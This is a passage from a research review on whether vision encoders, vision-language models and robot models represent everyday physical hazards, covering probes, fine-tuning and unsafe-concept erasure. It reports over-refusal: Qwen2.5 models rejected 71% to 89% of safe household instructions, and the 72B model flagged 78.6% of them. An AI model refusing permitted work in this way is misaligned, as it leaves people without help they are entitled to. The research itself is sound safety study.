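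The table shows one of those weaknesses. Matching parts by function, such as two handles, is the task closest to judging what a child could grab. SigLIP's own vectors did no better than guessing on it, while DINOv2 scored 41.1%. A probe trained on SigLIP's vectors might do better, but there is no evidence on this task that the vectors contained an answer that the language model ignored.

The comparison also favours the encoders. To judge which object is closer, the researchers trained a separate depth network on the encoder's output. For the matching tasks, they gave their program the exact positions of the dots, while the full model had to find them in the picture. In later work, Zhang criticises this kind of advantage and limits the main probe to the same positions that the model uses to answer, and much of the gap then disappears. When matching the same point across two views, Qwen3-VL-8B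 answered 77.0% correctly and the probe scored 80.4%. Newer models are also clearly better at this task than the Vicuna ones were, although the test items differ.

Matching parts of similar objects, such as the left legs of two animals, was still difficult. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 43.8%, and the probe at the answer position did no better. But when Zhang compared the vectors at the correct positions in the images, accuracy was 14 to 26 percentage points higher than with the answer-position probe across three models. The information had reached the language model but stayed with the image patches. The model barely compared the patches of one image with those of the other, so the result never reached the answer position.

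Names might matter here, because dangerous situations often lack them. A language model has the word "knife", but no single word for a knife whose handle sticks out over an edge. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that the gap between internal features and answers is much larger for things without names. But Zhang found almost the same gap for named and unnamed shapes once the probe had no extra information. Names improved the probe and the answers by similar amounts.

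### How many errors begin in the encoder?

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often the evidence for the right answer was present when a model answered wrongly. They asked two models about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 photographs. Their probe checks whether the vectors for an object's patches match the right word, such as "red", better than the alternatives. By this measure, the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

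A probe can be wrong in both directions, so they also calculated a lower limit. Let $p_0$ be the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence, and $q$ the share in which it finds none after the researchers have blurred or partly covered the object. If the probe says "no evidence" at least as often when evidence is truly missing as it does for these degraded images, the share μ of errors with usable evidence satisfies

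$$\mu \ge 1-\frac{p_0}{q}$$

For example, if $p_0$ is 0.16 and $q$ is 0.70, the evidence was present in at least 77% of errors. The actual lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

These shares probably do not apply to hazards. Captions mention colours often, which encourages encoders to represent them during training, and the probe depends on the language model having a word for the answer. For a jutting handle or a missing guard rail, the encoder could account for a much larger share of the errors. Even for colour, material and shape, missing evidence could explain up to 39% of Qwen's errors under the cautious estimate.

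Other studies also find that models underuse the image when they answer. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, raised accuracy in several model families without training by highlighting the image regions that the models' deeper layers already attended to. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) found that models misjudged the slant of textured surfaces even though probes could read it from their vision modules, including those built on CLIP and SigLIP. Takishita, Gala and colleagues, in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, argue from experiments on three CLIP-based models that a language model can also partly make up for a weak encoder. A system can therefore answer correctly even when its encoder hasn't done all the visual processing.

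### What language models know about danger from text

A system that receives the right cues still has to know that together they indicate danger. *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this knowledge in language models, using text alone. The instructions in the test, such as to place a metal fork in a microwave, contain only harmless words but can have dangerous results.

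They combined household objects with places to put them, which gave 650 pairs and 10,000 sentences. A pair counts as unsafe only if the object and the place together cause a physical problem, such as a fire or a burst container. Every object and every place appears in both safe and unsafe sentences, so no single word is enough to identify a sentence as unsafe. A classifier based on word counts had an AUC of 0.497, which is about chance.

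PRISM, a linear probe on a middle-to-late layer of Qwen2.5-3B, reached 0.905 when the same pairs could appear in training and testing. A control with reassigned labels reached 0.735, so much of PRISM's score came from memorisation. On pairs absent from training, PRISM scored 0.718 and the control 0.398. The control falls below 0.5 because of the balancing. When a pair labelled unsafe is left out of training, the remaining pairs with the same object are more often safe, so the probe tends to wrongly predict safe. PRISM scored above 0.5 despite this, so the language model's vectors contain some knowledge of how objects and places interact. Its score may be slightly too high, since the researchers chose the layer using data that included the test pairs.

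The models did worse when asked directly whether each instruction was safe. On 2,000 of the sentences, PRISM had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe sentences) of 67.1%, while Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters scored between 53.8% and 57.7%. The Qwen2.5 models rejected most of the unsafe instructions, but also 71% to 89% of the safe ones. These models date from 2024, and current ones may judge better.

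Recognizing situational danger takes similar knowledge, so this result makes it more plausible that an encoder needs to deliver only the fork, the microwave and their relative positions. But a model may recall a fact less reliably from a picture than from words. *Too Late to Recall*, by Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, reports that many vision-language models recall facts less well than the language models inside them. The researchers attribute this to the model having to identify the object in a picture before it can recall facts about it. If it identifies the object only in a late layer, the earlier layers that would have recalled the fact have already run.

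### Robot models at the moment of harm

In a robot, a danger signal can also be lost between the language model and the robot's movements. *Beyond Behaviour* (Vo and Phung, 2026) examined three vision-language-action models, GR00T N1.7, VLA-JEPA and X-VLA, using 1,506 AI-generated videos in which a robot causes harm, for example by starting a kitchen fire or stabbing someone. The models received one frame at a time with the instruction "complete the household task".

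For each frame, the researchers measured how unusual the change in a model's vectors was compared with changes in calm parts of the videos. Leaving out a small correction for stability, the score is

$$Q_t=\sqrt{\sum_j\frac{(\delta_{t,j}-\mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}}$$

where $\delta_{t,j}$ is the change per second in the vector's j-th number since the previous frame, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of that change in calm frames.

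In the encoders and language models, Q peaked when the harm became visible, while the part that generates movements reacted less. However, a falling mug or a burst of flame also changes the picture abruptly. When Vo and Phung compared frames with similar amounts of motion and other visual change, the difference from calm frames shrank to about a third of its original size. The remaining difference could reflect harm or visual changes that their measurements missed. The language model in GR00T N1.7 still showed a significant response after the harm began, even when the researchers also matched the type of danger and the time into the clip.

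The study provides little evidence about noticing hazards in advance. Calm frames could already contain a hazard whose consequences were not yet visible. A pan handle over the edge of a stove would be part of the baseline, and only the spill would count as the event. An encoder could therefore produce the peak without representing the hazard.

To see where the robots would move, the researchers estimated the positions of the gripper and the danger from single frames and recreated them in a simulator. They scored each movement by dividing the reduction in the gripper's distance to the danger by the length of its movement. A gripper that moves 4 cm and ends up 3 cm closer scores 0.75, and anything above 0.5 counted as heading straight for the danger. Heading straight for the danger was the most common result for all three models on one set of videos and for two of them on the other, where X-VLA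 moved towards, away from and past the danger about equally often.

This doesn't mean that the models detected the danger and went ahead anyway. The danger is often at the object the robot is handling, so a robot completing its task would reach there regardless. Vo and Phung acknowledge that without the same measurement on calm frames, they cannot tell whether danger changed the movements. The models were also acting on unfamiliar generated videos, without their usual wrist camera.

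Training a model to control a robot may weaken useful visual information. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) compared a vision-language model, Molmo2-ER, with a version trained for robot control. In the original, depth was most readable in the last layers of the language model. After robot training, depth readability fell most in those layers. A later stage may therefore degrade a cue that the encoder delivered intact, such as the depth a robot needs to judge whether a cup is near the edge of a table.

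### What hazard benchmarks can say about the encoder

Benchmarks test the encoder and later stages together. HomeSafe-Bench, the source of 306 of the videos that Vo and Phung used, measures how well vision-language models detect unsafe actions by household robots. ForesightSafety-VLA tests the safety of vision-language-action models. Both are closer to real use than a probe for bicycles, but their scores give uneven evidence about encoders.

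If a model reliably distinguishes scenes that differ only in a hazard, its encoder must have kept the cues that separate them. Without such matched pairs, a model may score well by relying on other clues, such as a robot holding a knife or a fire that has already started. Repeating the test with blank images, as Fu and colleagues did, would show how much of the score comes from the wording of the questions.

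A model that raises many false alarms can also score well on a benchmark made up only of hazards. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that Wang and colleagues tested recognised 93.5% of the unsafe instructions, but it also flagged 78.6% of the safe ones.

A low benchmark score does not show which stage failed. InternVL3.5 would fail a benchmark about truck indicators completely, even though its encoder and most of its language model had worked correctly. Testing the model on a written description of the same scene can narrow down the cause. If the model misses the danger there too, it lacks the relevant knowledge or fails to apply it, and a better encoder alone would not be enough. If it recognises the danger in the text but not in the image, the fault lies somewhere between processing the pixels and using the visual cues, and separating those stages requires probes and interventions on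 the model's internal vectors. Outside researchers can run the text comparison on closed frontier models, but not the probes or interventions, because they cannot access the internal vectors.

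## Can fine-tuning recover hazard features that pretraining never supervised?

Fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model further for a particular purpose, can make a hazard easier to detect from an encoder's output. If fine-tuning changes the encoder itself, the encoder can also learn to represent hazards it used to discard. The first effect alone could explain most of the published gains. Few studies test hazards that were missing from the tuning data, and some kinds of tuning make a system worse at recognising things.

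### What each kind of tuning can change

The smallest change is to add a new head, a small network trained on the output of a frozen encoder. The simplest head is a linear probe. A developer can also train the projector between the encoder and a language model, and may tune the language model too.

Low-rank updates can reach the encoder too. They leave a weight matrix W as it is and add the product of two thin matrices:

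$$W'=W+BA$$

If W is a 1,152 × 1,152 matrix, it holds 1,327,104 weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold 36,864 weights, less than 3% as many. Training adjusts only the weights in A and B, whereas full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model.

A new head and a new projector share a hard limit. Let f be the frozen encoder and g everything that comes after it. For two images $x_1$ and $x_2$,

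$$f(x_1)=f(x_2)\quad\Rightarrow\quad g(f(x_1))=g(f(x_2))$$

whatever g is. If a kitchen with a jutting pan handle and one with the handle turned in produce the same vectors, no later stage can warn about only one of them. The same holds for low-rank updates that touch only the language model. The vectors have to match everywhere the encoder passes them on, which in Qwen3-VL includes three intermediate levels.

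Embeddings are rarely exactly equal, so the limit is usually a matter of degree. Suppose the handle shifts the embedding by an average of d in the most favourable direction, and all other differences between kitchens give it a standard deviation of σ in that direction. If the spread is normal and both cases are equally common, the best possible accuracy is Φ(d/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 54% for a shift of 0.2σ and 84% for a shift of 2σ. With more training data, a head can get closer to this accuracy but cannot exceed it.

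*Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) points out that a robot model with a frozen encoder depends on that encoder having captured everything relevant to action, such as the exact position of each object. The paper therefore uses a robot model whose encoder was updated during earlier training.

Unfreezing removes the limit because the two photographs still differ in their pixels, and probably in the encoder's earlier layers. Suppose the encoder's last step computes **f** = W**h** from an earlier layer's output **h**, and W maps both kitchens to the same **f** even though $\mathbf{h}_1$ and $\mathbf{h}_2$ differ. A head scores danger as **v**·**f** and starts undecided, with a probability of one half for each kitchen. One training step on the two correctly labelled photographs, with a small step size η, gives

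$$W'=W+\frac{\eta}{2}\,\mathbf{v}\,(\mathbf{h}_1-\mathbf{h}_2)^{\top}$$

The outputs for the two kitchens now differ by $\frac{\eta}{2}\lVert\mathbf{h}_1-\mathbf{h}_2\rVert^2\,\mathbf{v}$. Training has made the output depend on a difference that was already present in the earlier layer. This change to W has rank one, so a low-rank update could also produce it.

The step makes W preserve the difference only because the training data contain both kitchens with different labels. Two photographs are far too few, because they will differ in other ways, and the update would preserve a difference in a towel's position as readily as the difference in the handle.

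### Predicting fear of spiders

The clearest comparison of a frozen and an unfrozen encoder comes from research on phobias. *SpiderNets* (Pegler, Steyrl and colleagues, 2025) adapted four vision encoders to predict how frightening people find a picture. It used 313 spider-related images that 148 adults with a fear of spiders had rated from 0 to 100. The models trained on the average ratings of half the participants and were tested on how well their predictions for new images matched the ratings of the other half.

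The researchers added a new head with three hidden layers to each encoder and trained the head while the encoder stayed frozen. They then unfroze the encoder and continued training. The table gives the share of variance explained (R²) by single models and by ensembles, which average ten predictions for each image.

| Encoder | Frozen | Fully tuned | Frozen, ensemble | Fully tuned, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
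| ResNet50 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| DeiT | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| DINOv2 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Unfreezing the encoder added at most 0.03 to the score. For single DINOv2 models, the 95% range was 0.52 to 0.66 with the encoder frozen and 0.53 to 0.67 with it tuned. Nearly all the information that the tuned model used was therefore already in the frozen embeddings, and the new head made it usable. The ensemble scores are slightly inflated because the ten models together trained on more of the images than any single model did.

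None of the four encoders learned from captions. Three learned from ImageNet's category labels, which include several kinds of spider. The fourth, DINOv2, learned without labels and did best. Pretraining can evidently produce features useful for predicting fear of spiders without any supervision on fear or on spiders.

Agreement between raters would allow an R² of about 0.97, so roughly a third of the predictable variance is still unexplained. More images would probably not help a head on frozen DINOv2 much. Its R² rose from 0.28 with 50 images to 0.60 with all 313, and the fitted curve levels off at 0.60. Full fine-tuning might improve more with additional data, since about 250 training images per run are very few for teaching an encoder new features.

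The test images were new, but like the training images, they all had to do with spiders, so the results don't show whether a model tuned on spider images would respond to a snake or a steep drop. The ratings also measure fear in people with a phobia, and many of the spiders they fear are harmless.

### Learning to zoom in on hazards

In *Fine-Grained RLAIF for Visual Safety*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated 1,200 images of laboratories, homes, workplaces and scenes with weapons, each containing a small or inconspicuous hazard, such as a smudged chemical label. They paired each image with an innocent-sounding question, such as whether the liquid in a bottle could be used to rinse glassware. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 80% of the images and kept the rest for testing.

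The model could request an enlarged crop of any part of the image before answering. Training was by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R=0.3\,R_{\text{evidence}}+0.1\,R_{\text{format}}+0.6\,R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

The evidence reward is 1 if the crop's CLIP similarity to a listed hazard term exceeds 0.4, and 0 otherwise. The format reward requires that the request for a crop be written correctly and also earn the evidence reward. For the reasoning reward, a language model checks whether the answer names a listed hazard and explains why it is dangerous. The model being fine-tuned produced six responses to each question, and training favoured those that scored above their average.

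The table shows accuracy in per cent. In the "correction" row, the model revised its answer after receiving the list of hazards in the image.

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Chemical | Home | Industrial | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.1 | 25.0 | 17.9 | 30.0 |
| Crops, no training | 60.0 | 40.0 | 21.4 | 37.5 |
| Correction | 88.2 | 90.3 | 82.2 | 86.9 |
| Crops and training | 91.4 | 93.0 | 86.7 | 92.5 |

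The trained model's gain over the original model is far too large to be chance. Its average lead of four points over the correction method could be chance, because the test set has only about 240 images. But the correction method was given a list of the hazards, while the trained model had to find them without one.

Removing the reasoning reward reduced accuracy the most, removing the evidence reward reduced it less, and removing the format reward had little effect. Changing the evidence reward's threshold had a moderate effect on accuracy, which was 87.2% at 0.30, 90.0% at 0.40 and 85.6% at 0.50. The average number of crops fell from 2.90 at the lowest threshold to 0.85 at the highest.

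Part of the improvement probably comes from learning how to answer. Xu and colleagues show one example from each of the four domains, and in every one the original model already advised against the risky action. It failed because it didn't name the hazard or explain the risk, which the reasoning reward trains the model to do. The test also doesn't measure false alarms on safe scenes, so it's unclear how often the trained model would raise them.

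Zooming in can get around the frozen-encoder limit for small objects, because the encoder computes new vectors for each crop. If a crop covers a quarter of the picture's width and height and the system enlarges it to full size, a label in it spans 16 times as many patches. Zooming in works better for a smudged label than for a toddler near a stove, because the crop has to include both the child and the pan to show the danger.

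Like CLIP-filtering, the evidence reward could pass CLIP's blind spots on to the model. A crop of a safe pan might match "pan handle over the edge" about as well as a crop of a dangerous one. The model would then learn to look at pans, and only the reasoning reward could train it to check the handle. Replacing CLIP with newer encoders, including SigLIP 2, brought moderate gains.

All the test images came from the same four domains and the same image generator as the training images, so the study does not test unfamiliar types of hazard. It also does not compare the encoder before and after training, so it is unclear whether the model learned to represent new features or learned where to look and what to write.

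### Does tuning change the encoder itself?

Song, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, examined encoders after training them as part of a vision-language model. They joined SigLIP 2 to Qwen2.5 language models and trained every part on about three million examples, then continued on 20,000 more with either supervised tuning or preference tuning. Supervised tuning trains the model to reproduce a good answer. Preference tuning, which the researchers class as a form of reinforcement learning, trains it to favour the good answer over a worse one to the same question.

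To find out what the encoder had gained, they froze it and attached it to a new language model. This model averaged 52.4% on 16 visual question-answering tests with the original 400-million-parameter SigLIP 2 encoder, 54.6% with the encoder from supervised tuning, and 55.6% with the one from preference tuning. Since the language model was new each time, the improvement must have come from the encoder. CLIP and DINOv2 encoders also improved, by about three points each.

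Training with a language model can therefore improve an encoder already trained on billions of captioned images, but the gains were uneven. For SigLIP 2, preference tuning added 7.3 points on reading text and charts but only 1.8 on the tests that depend most on visual detail. None of the tests concerned hazards, and the gains could come from features that the encoder already had but that were hard to use.

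Song and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO, the algorithm that Xu and colleagues used. A linear probe for ImageNet categories scored 53.9% on the resulting encoder and 52.0% on the encoder from supervised tuning. Without a score from before training, this comparison can't show whether GRPO improved the encoder or supervised tuning harmed it.

They also traced which image patches the training signal affected most. These were mainly the ones relevant to the question, such as the curtains for a question about curtains, and preference tuning focused the signal on them more tightly. This suggests a way to teach situational danger. A developer could write two answers about a kitchen that differ only in whether the pan handle sticks out, which would direct the training signal at the handle. However, the comparison between the two methods is not quite even, because preference tuning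 also uses the worse answers.

### Skills that tuning barely improves

Fine-tuning on examples does not always recover a missing feature. *VisOnlyQA* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether vision-language models can judge simple geometry, such as lengths, angles and sizes. People scored 95% on the computer-generated figures. The researchers fine-tuned several open models on seven of the tasks, using 10,000 examples per task and training a separate copy of each model for each task.

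After tuning, every model was nearly perfect at comparing the sizes of three-dimensional objects. The models hardly improved at judging the angle between such objects, even though the training and test figures came from the same generator. Of the two tasks, judging angle is closer to judging the direction of a pan handle or a pedestrian.

A low score before tuning doesn't show that tuning will fail. The models started at chance when judging areas in flat figures, and the larger ones improved a great deal with tuning. This counts against the explanation that tuning helps only with what a model can already partly do, although the size and angle scores fit it. Before tuning, the models scored 38% to 72% on size, where guessing gives 33%, and 18% to 30% on angle, where guessing gives 20%.

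The gain from tuning depended on the language model. InternVL2-4B and InternVL2-8B have the same encoder design, with 304 million parameters, but different language models. Tuning raised the 4B model's average on the seven tasks from 34.1% to 57.7%, and the 8B model's from 35.0% to 64.6%. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that the language model limits how well a system can use its encoder's output. If tuning updated the encoders too, training with the larger language model may also have produced a better encoder, an effect that Song and colleagues found in their own models.

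These models date from 2024, and the tasks are abstract. Still, the uneven gains resemble the results of more practical tests, in which tuning on counting examples helped only a little and the driving-tuned model could only guess which of a truck's indicators was on.

### How tuning can distort features

Full fine-tuning can also damage features that pretraining learned well. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explain this with a simple linear model in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. In their model, training changes the encoder's response only to patterns in the tuning data. The head adjusts to this change and then makes errors on other patterns, for which the encoder's response stayed the same.

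Suppose a pretrained feature responds equally to jutting pan handles ($x_1$) and cables across walkways ($x_2$), and the correct danger score is $x_1+x_2$. The model computes

$$\text{score}=v\,(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ belong to the encoder and both start at 1, and v is a new head that starts at 0. The tuning data contain handles but no cables. If only the head trains, v rises to 1 and the model is right about cables too.

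If fine-tuning updates every parameter, $v$ and $b_1$ rise until their product is 1, which fits every handle. With very small steps, $v^2-b_1^2$ keeps its starting value of −1, so training stops at $b_1\approx1.27$ and $v\approx0.79$. The tuning data contains no cables, so $b_2$ stays at 1. A cable now scores 0.79 instead of 1, even though the model fits its tuning data perfectly.

Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in ten pairs of datasets, using encoders that included CLIP. Compared with training only a linear head, full fine-tuning raised average accuracy on familiar kinds of images from 83% to 85% but lowered it on unfamiliar ones from 66% to 59%. Their remedy, training the head first and then unfreezing the encoder, was one percentage point more accurate than ordinary full fine-tuning on familiar images and ten points more accurate on unfamiliar ones. In the example above, the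 head would already be correct at v = 1 when the encoder is unfrozen, so nothing else would change.

The theory assumes that the pretrained features are good. When they were not, full fine-tuning did better than a linear head on unfamiliar images. An encoder that recognises many kinds of venomous snake could lose some of that ability when a developer tunes it on kitchen accidents. But if it never represented cables across walkways, $b_2$ is close to zero from the start, and freezing the encoder would not preserve any ability to detect them.

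Later results suggest that the damage can be small. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet raised CLIP ViT-B/32's accuracy from 63.4% to 74.9% on familiar images and lowered it only from 57.4% to 56.6% on unfamiliar ones. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Kumar and colleagues, because the baseline is CLIP matching images with category names, not a trained linear head. WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the original and tuned models, reached 58.1% on unfamiliar images but gave up some of the gain on familiar ones. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) describes other methods that keep the tuned model's features close to the original ones, and reports that combining these methods with weight averaging works better still.

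### What robot training overwrites

Training a vision-language model to control a robot is an especially narrow kind of tuning. In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) compared the robot model OpenVLA with Prismatic, the vision-language model it came from. Prismatic had to say where a given symbol was among several boards, while OpenVLA had to put a carrot on the correct board. The last column of the table shows a version of OpenVLA with additional training meant to preserve its visual features.

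| Symbols | Prismatic | OpenVLA | OpenVLA, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Shapes | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Traffic signs | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Public-information signs | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Weather symbols | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

OpenVLA kept its success rate on colours, probably because robot instructions often mention them, but lost much of it on signs. Robot training may filter features a second time, after captions, because it rewards only those that help with the demonstrated tasks. Some of the difference could also come from the test, since placing a carrot is a different task from answering a question.

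A linear probe showed less damage. Its accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories fell from 79.9% to 77.5% after the researchers fine-tuned OpenVLA further on 1,400 demonstrations. When they also aligned the model's middle layers, training it to keep their vectors close to those of a separate frozen encoder, accuracy reached 82.1%. Aligning the middle layers helped the robot more than aligning the model's own encoder, so Kachaev and colleagues conclude that most of the damage occurs where the model combines images with language. As the table shows, alignment did little to restore performance on the signs.

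When OpenVLA's encoder was frozen during this training, the robot succeeded in at most 5% of attempts. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the frozen features and the rest of the model, which was still changing. Other robot models work with frozen encoders, so the failure may be specific to the researchers' set-up.

Larger losses are harder to interpret. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), robot training cut Qwen3-VL's score on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model had evidently stopped giving usable answers, though its encoder may have been nearly intact.

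Mixing ordinary visual questions into the training did not prevent this collapse. Yet *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports that training on both kinds of data together preserved most of its model's ability to answer visual questions. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) tries to restore lost abilities without further training, by merging the robot model's weights with those of the original. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports more encouraging results for robot models that learn a series of tasks. A review, *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), found little evidence on whether web knowledge survives robot training. Shielding the vision-language part of the model from the training signal for movements reduces the damage, but the review found no study with matched training budgets that restored what had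 been lost.

### Erasing unsafe concepts

Some safety tuning deliberately removes information about danger. Safe-CLIP is a version of CLIP fine-tuned to move the embeddings of violent, sexual and other unsafe material towards those of harmless counterparts, so that a search for something unsafe would return something safe. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* argues that this kind of unlearning makes a model worse at telling safe from unsafe content.

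HySAC keeps safe and unsafe material apart by representing images and captions in a curved space, with safe material near the centre and unsafe material further out. It was trained on the same data as Safe-CLIP, 165,000 sets that each contain a safe image and caption and an unsafe version of both. The training changed CLIP's two encoders through low-rank updates of rank 16.

The table shows how often each model's first choice was the correct unsafe match, in per cent.

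| Search | CLIP | Safe-CLIP | HySAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe caption to image, unsafe images only | 73.1 | 58.0 | 81.4 |
| Unsafe image to caption, unsafe captions only | 72.8 | 56.0 | 82.2 |
| Unsafe image to caption, safe and unsafe captions | 67.1 | 32.1 | 80.5 |

The same data could therefore weaken or strengthen a model's ability to recognize unsafe content, depending on the training objective. HySAC also scores higher because it shifts each query towards the unsafe region before searching.

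Safe-CLIP may still be able to recognise danger despite its low scores. It is designed to return safe material, so it should do badly in the last row, where safe captions compete with unsafe ones. It still found the right match more than half the time when every option was unsafe. Its image embeddings may separate knives from harmless objects as well as CLIP's do, and a linear probe for weapons on both encoders would settle this. The comparison of classifiers for unsafe images could have given an indication, but it leaves Safe-CLIP out.

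The unsafe categories include weapons, blood and cruelty but not everyday hazards, so erasure is most likely to impair recognition of kind-level danger and visible harm. A home robot has to recognise a knife on the floor even if its developer never wants it to show anyone a picture of a stabbing, so an encoder tuned to treat the knife and the stabbing alike would be a poor choice for that robot.

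### How to tell a new feature from a latent one

An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations for a gain from tuning. It would need many matched pairs of photographs. Some pairs would differ only in the direction of a pan handle, and others only in whether a cable crosses a walkway. The tuning data would leave out the cable pairs.

Researchers would train a flexible head on the frozen encoder's full grid of patch vectors and fully fine-tune a copy of the encoder, using more and more of the handle pairs for both. If the head eventually matched the tuned copy, the feature was latent. If the head levelled off near chance while the tuned copy kept improving, tuning had created a feature that the original output lacked. Probes on the original encoder's earlier layers could then show whether tuning had built the feature from information already in those layers. SpiderNets comes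 closest to this design, but it has too few images to show what an unfrozen encoder could learn.

Two controls would help interpret the result. Training one copy of the encoder to name the colour of the cabinets in the same photographs would test whether any training on kitchens makes handles easier to read. Training an encoder from scratch on the handle pairs alone would show how much the result depends on pretraining.

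The cable pairs would test whether the benefit extends to other hazards. Researchers would use a few labelled pairs to fit the same small probe to the original and tuned encoders, then compare their scores on about 1,000 new images. A higher score for the tuned encoder would mean that tuning on handles had improved something more general, such as how it represents the positions of objects. A lower score would suggest that tuning had distorted its features. Attaching each encoder to the same fresh language model, as Song and colleagues did, would then show whether a complete system can use the difference.

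## Do encoders trained without captions, or on fuller captions, notice more?

Encoders trained without captions often represent distances and positions more clearly than caption-trained ones. But the gap narrows when both kinds learn from similar images, and image-only training has its own weaknesses, so captions explain only part of what encoders miss. Nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison that tests them on hazards.

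### Pictures that CLIP confuses

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for visibly different images that CLIP can barely tell apart. They kept pairs whose embeddings had a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called them CLIP-blind pairs. One pair differs in whether a dog faces left or right.

*Eyes Wide Shut? Exploring the Visual Shortcomings of Multimodal LLMs* tests models with questions about 150 pairs of images and counts a pair as correct only if the model answers correctly for both images. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right. Of the models tested in late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini did better. A model scores below chance if it tends to give the same answer for both images, as it would if their embeddings were nearly identical.

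Tong and colleagues sorted the differences into nine patterns and built a second test for CLIP-type models, with 15 image pairs per pattern. A model must match both images in a pair to the right descriptions, so guessing should again score about 25%. The table gives percentage scores for CLIP and two later caption-trained models.

| Pattern | CLIP ViT-L/14 | SigLIP | DFN ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
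| Orientation and direction | 13.3 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| Presence of specific features | 13.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| Position and relation | 13.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| State and condition | 20.0 | 53.3 | 73.3 |
| Viewpoint | 13.3 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Colour and appearance | 53.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Average of all nine | 19.3 | 37.8 | 39.3 |

The later models are much better at state and viewpoint but still close to chance on direction and position, which matter most for a pan handle. The samples are small, so a score of two pairs out of 15 has a 95% range of about 2% to 40%. CLIP ViT-L/14 is also at a disadvantage because the researchers chose the pairs based on its mistakes. For the same reason, the pairs cannot show that DINOv2 notices more in general.

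Two embeddings with a similarity above 0.95 can still encode the difference between their images. In the earlier example of a spare direction with ε = 0.1, the embeddings of two otherwise identical kitchens have a similarity of 1 − 2ε², or 0.98. They could count as a CLIP-blind pair even though a linear probe could tell them apart.

Something similar may happen in real encoders. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) reports that two-dimensional orientation can be estimated accurately from the CLIP encoder in LLaVA 1.5 and 1.6 and from the SigLIP encoder in LLaVA-OneVision. Some failures on direction must therefore arise later in the system. Tong and colleagues had attributed failures to the encoder partly because LLaVA-1.5 did poorly on the same patterns as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7. But with only nine patterns, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation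 of 0.7 is roughly 0.07 to 0.93.

Further training can also reduce these confusions in CLIP. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) improved CLIP's results on CLIP-blind pairs by aligning its embeddings with those of DINOv2. *un²CLIP* (2025) shows examples that CLIP gets right only after fine-tuning for visual detail.

### The same images with and without captions

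CLIP and DINOv2 learned from different images, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of captions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO, the forerunner of DINOv2, on the same 10 million images with the same encoder design. Linear probes gave these accuracies in per cent:

| Task | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories | 65.8 | 66.4 |
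| Car models | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| Bird species | 52.3 | 43.0 |
| Flower species | 78.7 | 80.7 |

Captions helped most with car models, which people often name. They might also help with venomous snakes for that reason, but this is no reason to expect a benefit for situational danger. When the researchers joined each encoder to a language model, CLIP scored 7.5 points higher on questions about text in images, while the two encoders were within 0.3 points of each other on general questions, reasoning, and documents and charts.

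Liu and colleagues also looked for pairs of images that one encoder confused and the other told apart. CLIP tended to group images by object type and visible text, while DINO grouped them by colour and style. DINO was also less sensitive to changes in orientation, probably because its self-supervised training rewards similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture. If the alterations include mirror images, for instance, training discourages the encoder from distinguishing left from right. Training without captions could therefore make the direction of a pan handle harder to detect.

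Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, repeated the comparison on two billion web images. They trained CLIP with the captions and Web-DINO, which uses DINOv2's method, without them. They joined each frozen encoder to the same language model and gave it 16 visual question-answering tests. At two billion parameters, CLIP averaged 53.0% and Web-DINO 50.8%. CLIP's lead came mainly from the tests on text and charts, while Web-DINO was slightly ahead on the tests that depend most on visual detail (56.4% to 55.0%). CLIP largely stopped improving beyond three billion parameters, and Web-DINO overtook it at five billion.

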